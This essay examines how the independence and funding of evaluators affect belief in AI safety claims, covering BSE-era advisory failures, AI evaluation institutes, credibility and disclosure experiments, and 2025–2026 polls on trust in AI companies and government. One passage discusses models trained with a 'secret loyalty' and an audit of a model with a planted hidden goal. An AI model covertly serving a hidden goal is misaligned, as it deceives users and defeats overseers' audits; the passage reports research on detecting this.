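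A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, concluded in 2000 that the ministry had not made a policy of favouring producers over consumers and that the government had not lied. Officials and ministers sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, and they feared that the public would panic if told about the uncertainty. Phillips said the object of the way they presented the matter "was sedation" (quoted by an MP in Hansard, 2001).

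Officials also misunderstood scientists' advice. The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, concluded from a slaughterhouse demonstration that workers could easily remove the whole spinal cord, the most dangerous part. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* recounts that the committee saw no need for further measures against contamination because it thought there was none. Ministry officials knew there was some contamination, but took the advice to mean that it did not matter.

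Everyone in that exchange could have been honest, and the committee did not need the beef industry's money. It lacked a fact that the officials knew, and the officials did not realise that its advice depended on that fact. Outsiders could have given equally sincere and misleading reassurance if they had tested Anthropic's public bioweapon filters without knowing that contractors were working without them.

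The committee also advised on almost every decision the government made about BSE, which was more than its members had expected or, to some extent, wanted. When scientists give policy advice as well as scientific advice, ministers can point to the experts instead of defending their decisions themselves. The government responded to the crisis by setting up a separate Food Standards Agency, which, according to Just Food, gave the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing. A separate agency removes the conflict between promoting beef sales and regulating beef safety, but its experts still rely on others to tell them what happens in slaughterhouses.

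### AI bodies in late 2026

Governments have set up several bodies to judge advanced AI, and they have constituted them quite differently.

| Body | Appointment, money and staff | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with public money and government staff | Voluntary agreements with developers | Its own research and selected test results |
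| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the Commerce Department, with federal money and staff | Voluntary agreements with developers | Some evaluations, with others classified |
| International network of institutes | Ten members, each of which pays for and staffs its own institute; the UK coordinates in 2026 | Through its members | Joint guidance on methods |
| International AI Safety Report | An academic chair and independent writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Reviews existing research | The writers decide, but make no specific policy recommendations |

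Neither of the national institutes fits Guston's definition well. Both employ scientists and care about their standing among researchers, but only government has formal authority over them. The British institute's position also partly resembles that of the old agriculture ministry, because the department that runs it wants AI to spread. Kanishka Narayan, the department's minister for AI and online safety, wrote in a foreword to the safety report that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and help to deliver prosperity. The institute does not regulate developers, so the conflict is milder than the one over beef, but the department would still not welcome a finding that a popular model was unsafe.

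The institute's choice of what to publish matters for the same reason. In 2024 it set out its approach, saying it would keep the details of its methods confidential and release only part of its results, leaving out commercially sensitive and national security material. It has good reasons for this, but selective publication makes an institute's favourable findings less convincing, just as it does a developer's.

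The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members with different industries to protect, which should make it harder for any one government to shape its methods. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should state their aims in advance and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They have not agreed on how much to share when a test concerns a dangerous ability. The network's *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators, covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out the areas where developers' claims most need checking: attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results.

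The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a boundary organisation, and its organisers avoided the IPCC's most controversial step, in which government delegates approve the text sentence by sentence. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominate a panel that gives only technical feedback on drafts, and Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the text, so a minister who dislikes a finding can treat it as the opinion of some academics. The published list of nominators includes China and the European Union but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

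The British government owns the report's copyright, and its AI institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute to which the chair, Yoshua Bengio, belongs. One of the writers works for Apollo Research, which sells evaluations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed a draft, as did about 30 civil society groups. The writers only had to consider the reviewers' comments. They name the reviewing organisations, but readers would learn more if they could also see what changes each company requested.

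The report is independent, but its writers don't have access to the evidence that developers hold. They can summarise what companies and researchers have made public, but they cannot settle a dispute about an unreleased model. An annual review also goes out of date quickly.

### Arguments over government evaluators

Government testers have advantages that a private firm would struggle to match. They have legal standing, even where the law gives them no power to demand a model, and they don't need developers' fees to pay their staff. Officials with security clearances can also compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. Governments could also commission tests from outside evaluators. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that some evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, which makes the lobbying look like an attempt to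 create business for the evaluators. He suggests that institutes and civil society groups commission the tests, to separate those who run them from those who call for them.

Because access is voluntary, government institutes depend on developers' cooperation just as private evaluators do. This weakens the argument that the institutes are more independent because developers don't pay them fees. A government can put pressure on a reluctant company, but most of the powers to do so belong to other departments with other aims.

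Political superiors can also punish a testing body for correct findings. Early in the Eisenhower administration, chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that a battery additive called ADX-2 was worthless and would eventually damage the battery. Their evidence helped a federal case against its manufacturer. The new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, fired the bureau's director, and Republican senators complained that the scientists had ignored the "play of the marketplace". The director got his job back after an uproar, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*. The bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that now houses CAISI.

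Another worry is that governments have little reason to look for bias in their own favour. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman discuss models with a "secret loyalty", which someone has trained to advance a particular person's or group's interests without telling the user. The US executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power but much less to look for loyalty to itself, even though staff in Congress and across the government draft memos and summarise evidence with the same few models. The executive branch also has a great deal of influence over developers, so a developer might tilt a model in the government's favour without being asked. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, worth up to $200 million each, and the Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they depend on.

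Dillingham and colleagues give no example of an American model with such a loyalty, and their main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over misinformation. Their argument is about incentives and is hard to fault on that point, but they overstate the secrecy when they describe the executive branch's evaluations as classified. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to be behind American ones. That result was useful to buyers and may well have been correct, but an American government would also be happy to publish it.

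They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, possibly in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. This would give the United States an evaluator accountable to different people, but its funding would be no more secure, as the office's closure in 1995 showed. In the meantime, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial models that officials already use. Their own evidence suggests this would be hard. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditing teams that found it had the model's internal parameters and training data, while the team that could only question the model did not find it.

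## Experiments on how funding, employer and disclosure change belief

The case studies of advisory bodies could not isolate the effect of an adviser's ties, because the advice and the circumstances differed along with the adviser. Experimenters can do better by giving everyone the same text and changing only the name of its author, employer or sponsor. Most such experiments concern medicine, food or small sums of money, and very few concern AI. Most also measure only how much belief changes. Few include a task with a correct answer, which a researcher needs to tell whether belief changed too much or too little.

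### Trusted and distrusted authors

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed current topics. One was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some booklets named its source as Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others named Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. The other topics had similar pairs of sources, and each article was written so that either source could plausibly have written it. In a survey five days earlier, about 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 per cent for Pravda.

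Immediately after reading, students moved towards the article's position in a net 23 per cent of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6 per cent when it was not. They learned the facts about equally well from both, so they had taken in what the distrusted sources wrote but were less often persuaded by it. The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36 per cent for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist moved slightly more opinions than Fortune magazine did.

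Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. The net changes were now about 12 and 14 per cent respectively. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect". More than half of the students could still name the source if asked, but Hovland and Weiss thought it no longer came to mind when the students gave an opinion on the topic.

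Later researchers had trouble reproducing the rise. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to find it in seven replications with a total of 656 people. They found that a trusted source lost its advantage over time when people were not prepared to argue against the message. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that the rise occurs reliably under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it.

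A trusted source's advantage therefore seems to fade more reliably than a distrusted source's message becomes more persuasive. Either change would narrow the gap between them. Someone who sensibly discounts a developer's "very low" risk rating may remember a month later only that the risk is supposed to be low. Later news stories could help by repeating who made the rating.

Only 61 students attended all three sessions of the original experiment, and they read the articles because a lecturer asked them to. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the trusted names increased belief or the distrusted names reduced it. The students' own opinions also mattered. They considered an article's conclusion justified in 72 per cent of cases when they already agreed with it and the source was trusted, but in only 37 per cent when neither was true.

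People also consider why a speaker takes a position. In an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), students read a politician's speech against a company accused of polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they had reason to expect the politician to side with business, apparently because they concluded that the facts must have persuaded him. Untrained readers can thus give more weight to a statement against the speaker's interest, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. It is less clear whether they do this when the interest appears only as a line about funding.

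### Employers and research partners

Critchley (2008) found that Australians trusted stem cell scientists at universities more than those at private companies, partly because they thought the university scientists had less selfish motives. But companies and public bodies now do a lot of research together, as they often do in AI testing, and an experiment that compares one employer with another does not show how people judge joint work.

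*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested how different combinations of research partners affect perceived fairness. In the first experiment, 526 Americans recruited online read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fat in food are harmful. Only the list of partners varied, covering all 15 possible combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants rated how fairly they expected the partnership to behave on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, 627 people judged a planned study of possible health benefits from genetically modified grain.

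Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the campaign group raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Neither the university nor the government agency reliably changed the rating. People who thought a partnership was less fair were also less willing to use its results when choosing their diet or to say that the government should pay attention to those results.

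Respectable partners seemed to repair some of the damage:

| Partners | Fairness, trans fat study | Fairness, modified grain study |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's with all three others | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The three others without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Each of these averages comes from only 26 to 44 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. When Besley and colleagues asked another 222 people to explain their views, 69 per cent of those who had read about a partnership with Kellogg's called the company a problem. Thirty per cent thought the other partners might keep it in check, although some only hoped so.

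Dislike of Kellogg's itself is unlikely to explain the effect, because the researchers chose the company after students in a pre-test viewed it more favourably than similar firms. The fairness scale may have exaggerated the effect, though. One of its seven items asked whether the partnership would slant its research to favour industry, and that item is likely to score lower whenever a company is involved. Participants also judged only a plan and never saw a result, so the experiments measured suspicion in advance rather than disbelief of a finding.

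These experiments give little reason to expect that a developer can reassure people by announcing joint testing with a government institute. A government agency's involvement did not measurably improve perceived fairness. It did make people more willing to rely on the trans fat research, but a different agency's involvement had no such effect in the grain study.

### Whether good work escapes the discount

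A careful reader would discount a sponsored study by the amount that sponsorship has probably distorted it. Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues (2012) tested how physicians do this. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, they sent 269 American specialists in internal medicine three abstracts each, reporting trials of invented drugs for cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as randomisation, sample size and length of follow-up. Each abstract named a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health as the funder, or mentioned no funder.

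The physicians recognised the differences in rigour. At the same level of rigour, they found company-funded trials less credible, and less useful as a basis for treatment, than trials with public funding or no stated funder. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down company studies by similar amounts whether their quality was high or low. A company therefore still gained from running a better trial.

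The Incidental Economist gives a reason why the physicians' discounting of company-funded trials could be rational, though it may look unfair to careful companies. An abstract describes how a trial was designed, but not whether the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If those practices are more common in company-funded research, a good design does not protect against them. The post adds that well-known scandals do not establish how much more common they are, so nobody can say whether the physicians discounted the trials by the right amount.

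Likewise, a developer can describe one excellent test in a system card and leave out others. Kesselheim's team recommended fuller reporting and independent checks for drug trials, but did not test whether readers would reward a company for adopting them.

Other experiments with doctors found no such drop in credibility. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug, with or without a statement that a drug company had funded the trial and employed one of its authors as a consultant. Among the 395 who completed the survey, those who saw the disclosure rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 among those who did not. The confidence interval makes a drop of more than about half a point unlikely. A randomised trial among general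 practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect.

What participants knew about each study's purpose could explain much of the disagreement. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, the American physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers wanted to study the role of funding disclosures. They may have shown the scepticism they thought a good doctor should have. The Dutch psychiatrists knew only that the survey was about how their profession evaluates research. When asked directly at the end, they agreed strongly that a drug company can influence results, giving the statement 8 out of 10. Yet those who were more suspicious of companies in general marked down the funded abstract no more than the rest did.

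This makes me-too scepticism in surveys a poor guide to how people read.

Doctors can say they are as distrustful as their colleagues and still not apply that distrust to the abstract they are reading. In ordinary reading, where nobody draws attention to the funding line, they probably discount findings less than the American result suggests.

The psychiatrists did respond to the trial's outcome, rating a trial in which the new drug did no better than an existing one 5.10 for credibility and a favourable trial 4.29. Tijdink and colleagues think the psychiatrists were allowing for journals' tendency to publish good news. But the psychiatrists gave no extra credit to an unfavourable result when a drug company had paid for the trial, although that is the closest thing in the experiment to a statement against interest. The students who read the politician's speech had a vivid account of the speaker's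 loyalties, while the psychiatrists had a short notice. Readers of a system card are more likely to see something like the short notice.

### Disclosure and the coin jars

Professions and regulators often require people to disclose conflicts of interest. Listeners can then allow for the bias, as the listener does in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse, because advisers exaggerate more and listeners discount the advice too little. Cain's doctoral thesis describes their experiment in full.

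The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators in a task that involved valuing six jars of coins, worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that the values lay between $10 and $30. They then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

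The experiment had three groups of advisers. In one, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the advice form said so. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. One of these two groups had to disclose this in large bold type directly below the advice, and the other did not disclose it. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they wrote.

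| Average per jar | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators moved further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but by less than $2.50, which was not statistically significant. They made larger errors and earned less, though the drop in earnings was just short of significance.

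Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. The results in the table fit both explanations.

Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, whose true average value was $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses missed by more in both directions. Cain therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of advisers who had no reason to exaggerate. On that measure, disclosure still increased the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

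Cain and his colleagues then ran a second experiment to deal with the problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of houses near their university, using photographs and details of each house. Estimators kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. Because estimators had better information of their own, they significantly discounted advice from advisers with a conflict of interest, and this tended to make their estimates more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings in much the same way as it had in the jar experiment.

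Listeners may discount a biased source's number too little because it is hard to ignore once heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

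Numbers in safety claims call for caution because they may influence even a regulator who knows they are biased. If a developer announced that its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, a regulator who knew that the developer had chosen a flattering test might settle on 95 per cent when the evidence supported no particular figure. As a precaution, the regulator's staff could write down their own estimate before reading the developer's.

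### Distrusted advice that people follow anyway

Disclosure can also lower trust in advice while making people more likely to follow it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed this by asking members of the public in Pittsburgh to choose between rolling die A and die B for small prizes. Die A clearly had the better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot preferred it. Each chooser received written advice from a stranger, who then watched them choose. In the conflicted groups, the adviser could win a prize only if the chooser took die B.

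The choosers saw the full list of prizes, so they did not need the adviser's knowledge. Only 7 per cent took the worse die when the adviser had no conflict of interest. That rose to 42 per cent when the adviser had a conflict but did not disclose it, and to 76 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who learned of the conflict trusted the advice less, were less pleased with their choice and reported more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request, because refusing feels unkind once both people know what the adviser stands to gain.

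A second experiment, mostly with students in North Carolina, offered a top prize of $50 instead of $20. The figure fell to 30 per cent without disclosure but stayed at 75 per cent with it. These stakes are still small, and few people would accept a dangerous product to avoid hurting a stranger's feelings.

In a third experiment, 75 per cent of choosers took the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53 per cent when the experimenters disclosed it privately. Choosers distrusted the advice about equally in both groups, so the private notice warned them just as well but put less pressure on them. In further experiments, the pressure also eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

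Someone reading a system card at home is under no such pressure, but an official who regularly meets a developer's staff and depends on its goodwill for access to its models might be. For officials in that position, it is better if a register or a third party discloses a conflict of interest, rather than the person who has it, and if the officials make their decision after the company's staff have left the room.

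Disclosure laws have had mixed results outside the laboratory. Several American states and the 2010 Affordable Care Act required drug companies to report gifts to doctors. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the average doctor then wrote fewer prescriptions for the medicines that companies were marketing, but the doctors who prescribed most were unaffected. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research finding that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, while the federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

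Those laws may have worked mainly by changing how doctors and companies behaved, since few patients are likely to have looked up the gifts their doctor received. Disclosing an AI reviewer's ties could likewise be worthwhile for its effect on how reviewers and developers behave, even if hardly any readers adjusted their beliefs. Sah and colleagues note that patients sometimes take a doctor's financial ties as a sign of expertise, and readers could make the same mistake about a reviewer's contract with a leading AI developer.

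### How much carries over to AI

Few experiments seem to have held an AI safety claim fixed and varied who vouches for it. Recent experiments have mostly varied other factors. *LLM or Human?* (2026) varied whether readers of research summaries were told that a language model had helped write them. It also reviews earlier work in which this kind of disclosure often lowered trust, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann. These results concern trust in text written with AI, and people who distrust such text may still believe a company's claim that its AI is safe.

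*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to testing the effect of an author's name by giving AI experts one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI. But each author's text was different, so a difference in the experts' reactions could have come from the argument rather than the name.

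Interviews give some idea of what people say they want. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, the two main reasons for greater trust appeared to be responsible authorities and personal experience of using a system. One interviewee wanted users to do the certifying. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study by Lassiter and Fleischmann, who interviewed American AI auditors and concluded that varied auditing methods and unequal access to information can reduce users' trust. They recommended that someone monitor the auditors. Such answers may not show how people will judge evidence, since what the Dutch psychiatrists said about sponsors did not predict how they read a sponsored trial.

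Of the older findings, suspicion of company involvement seems the most likely to apply to AI, because Besley's participants gave the profit motive as their reason and AI developers also have one. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since it might depend on how people already feel about a particular developer or about AI in general.

The physicians' ability to recognise rigour probably carries over less well to the public's judgement of AI safety tests, because they had trained for years to read trials that follow a familiar format. Few members of the public could tell a strong test of a model's hacking ability from a weak one, so most people may rely more on the name attached to it. If so, compared with a drug company seeking doctors' trust, a developer seeking the public's trust would gain less from improving its tests and more from finding a respected partner.

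The experiments also don't cover the ties most common in AI testing. They tested extreme cases (Pravda and Oppenheimer) and a simple one (a company paying for its own trial). Free access to models, which METR accepts, is less obvious. Readers might ignore such ties, treat them like direct payment, or take them as signs of expertise.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show readers one passage from a system card, attributed at random to the developer, a university, a government institute, an auditor paid by the developer or one paid from public funds. Half of the versions could describe a strong test and half a weak one, to show whether readers notice the difference and whether it changes the effect of the source. A follow-up a month later would show whether readers remembered who had made the claim. If the passage concerned an older model whose safeguards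 had since failed or held up, the researchers could also check which readers had been right to believe it.

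## Surveys of public trust in AI companies and their overseers

Pollsters have asked Americans many times whom they trust to build AI, to judge its safety and to set the rules. Respondents usually trust AI companies little and independent experts most, while their trust in the government depends heavily on the question. Most of these polls ask about AI in general, so they measure trust in those who make and check safety claims, and give only indirect evidence of whether people would believe a particular claim.

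### Who should decide, test and make the rules

In June, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the largest of these surveys, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19 per cent, the federal government and international bodies 20 per cent each, and independent experts 43 per cent.

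For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. It asked whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, but 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. When asked who should have the final say in such disputes generally, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent chose AI companies, and 35 per cent were unsure.

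Neither of Verasight's questions offered an outside tester as an answer. Gallup offered one in an earlier survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent wanted each company to do it. Many people evidently wanted more than one tester. Fifty-four per cent said the government should write the rules and 53 per cent said companies should write them together, but only 16 per cent would let each company write its own.

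People disagree when asked to choose a single overseer for AI companies. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a poll of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026, the most popular choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, at 23 per cent. Another 18 per cent chose an industry coalition, 13 per cent chose an international board of industry experts, and 20 per cent were not sure. (Just Capital attributes the 23 per cent to daily AI users, but the figure probably describes all adults, because Just Capital elsewhere gives the coalition's 18 per cent as the figure for all adults.) *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it.

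### Motives and competence

People might distrust a developer because they think it would mislead them or because they doubt it can tell whether its model is safe. The polls provide much more evidence about the first reason.

Verasight reminded respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry, and asked why. Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Nine per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. Most people with an opinion therefore suspected self-interest, even though a company that asks for limits on itself appears to be speaking against its own interest and ought to be more believable. They may have a point, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin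 a small one. But Verasight's answer option spelled out that argument, and some respondents may not have thought of it themselves.

CBS News (2026) let people name several motives in a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May. Seventy-eight per cent said that AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share said that the companies wanted to replace human workers. Yet 71 per cent also said that the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 per cent must have named both power and science as motives. Verasight's question did not allow for such mixed views.

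The surveys provide little evidence about whether the public thinks AI companies are competent. Only 15 per cent chose Verasight's option of giving companies the final say "since they understand the technology better than regulators", but someone could accept that companies understand the technology best and still not want them to have the final say. The 37 per cent in Gallup's survey who wanted companies to run safety tests presumably thought them capable of it. In Anthropic's survey, 75 per cent rated AI at least as good as people at research tasks, so the low trust in AI companies can't simply reflect a belief that their products don't work. None of these answers shows whether people think a company that can build a powerful model can also tell how dangerous it is.

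Many pollsters ask about "trust" or "responsible" use, which could cover either reason. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45 per cent of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent answered "not so much". In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025, and among adults under 30 the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so a respondent might have been thinking of a bank's chatbot or an employer's layoffs rather than a developer's safety tests.

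### Wanting rules without trusting the government

Support for regulating AI is strong in almost every poll. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

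Many of the same people doubt that the government will oversee AI well. Only 20 per cent in Anthropic's survey trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and 67 per cent in the CBS poll said that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October Associated Press poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either main party was better at handling AI.

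These answers are consistent, because people can want a rule and still expect officials to enforce it badly. A regulator therefore shouldn't take the 86 per cent who support safety standards as a measure of how many people would believe its verdict on a model.

Trust in the regulator also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67 per cent of adults surveyed in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows larger changes within each party, counting people who lean towards it. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats.

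Support for the government's powers is less partisan. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But a government institute's approval of a model might still reassure different people after an election, even if the same staff ran the same tests.

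Trust in governments varies even more between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81 per cent in Singapore and 76 per cent in Indonesia, but 39 per cent in Great Britain, 32 per cent in Japan and 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest of all. Two of the most prominent government institutes for testing AI, those of Britain and the United States, therefore have to persuade unusually sceptical publics.

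High trust in a government may reflect how people feel about it generally, or how willing they are to criticise it to a pollster, so it is not evidence that the government regulates AI well. Stanford HAI also cites a 25-country Pew survey from 2025, in which a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. A government institute's published evaluation may therefore carry less weight abroad than at home.

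### How the question changes the answer

The same Pew survey found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey of about the same time. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly", which is a different standard, but the wording may explain only part of the gap because the surveys also differed in other ways.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. The institute, a policy group that also polls voters, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. When they had to choose between a ban and allowing data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban and 21 per cent chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards, 38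 per cent chose the identically worded ban and 47 per cent chose the regulated data centres. Someone who quoted only one result could report either that most voters wanted a ban or that most did not.

Questions that compare the government with AI companies produce an even wider range of results:

| Survey | What it asked | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | At least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly | 25% | 33% |
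| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Which of the two they trust more to judge whether a model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Which should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release, with overlapping answers | 48% | 37% |
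| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether government or companies should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% |

Only Pew's survey found more trust in companies than in the government. Pew asked separately about confidence in companies to build AI responsibly and in the government to regulate it well, so respondents never had to choose between them. Someone with some confidence in the companies and none in the government might still prefer the government to judge whether a model is safe, since the company has more to gain from a favourable answer. Pew's phrase "U.S. companies" also includes firms that only use AI. A developer could quote Pew accurately to argue that the public trusts industry more than regulators, and a regulator could do the same with Verasight to argue the opposite.

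Offering an "unsure" option also affects survey results. More than half of Verasight's respondents had no opinion on whether the government or Anthropic should judge the model. When the same people could only choose "support" or "oppose", 89 per cent supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. The AI Policy Institute, which let people say they were unsure, found 71 per cent in favour of mandatory safety testing before release. The two proposals differ, but some of Verasight's 89 per cent probably had no firm view.

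### A developer's survey of trust in developers

The survey question was about AI companies as a group, so the finding that only 15 per cent trust them is less damaging to Anthropic's interests than it might seem. A company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals loses little when the whole industry scores badly, and may even gain.

The results on regulation suit Anthropic better, because evidence that the public wants regulation helps the company argue for its own policy proposals. Its post restates these after the results, and they include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and government authority to block or recall dangerous ones. Respondents' favourite way to make AI serve humanity was legal liability for harm, which 47 per cent put among their top three choices, compared with 29 per cent for independent watchdogs with real power. That finding is less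 convenient for Anthropic, whose summary of its proposals in the post does not mention liability.

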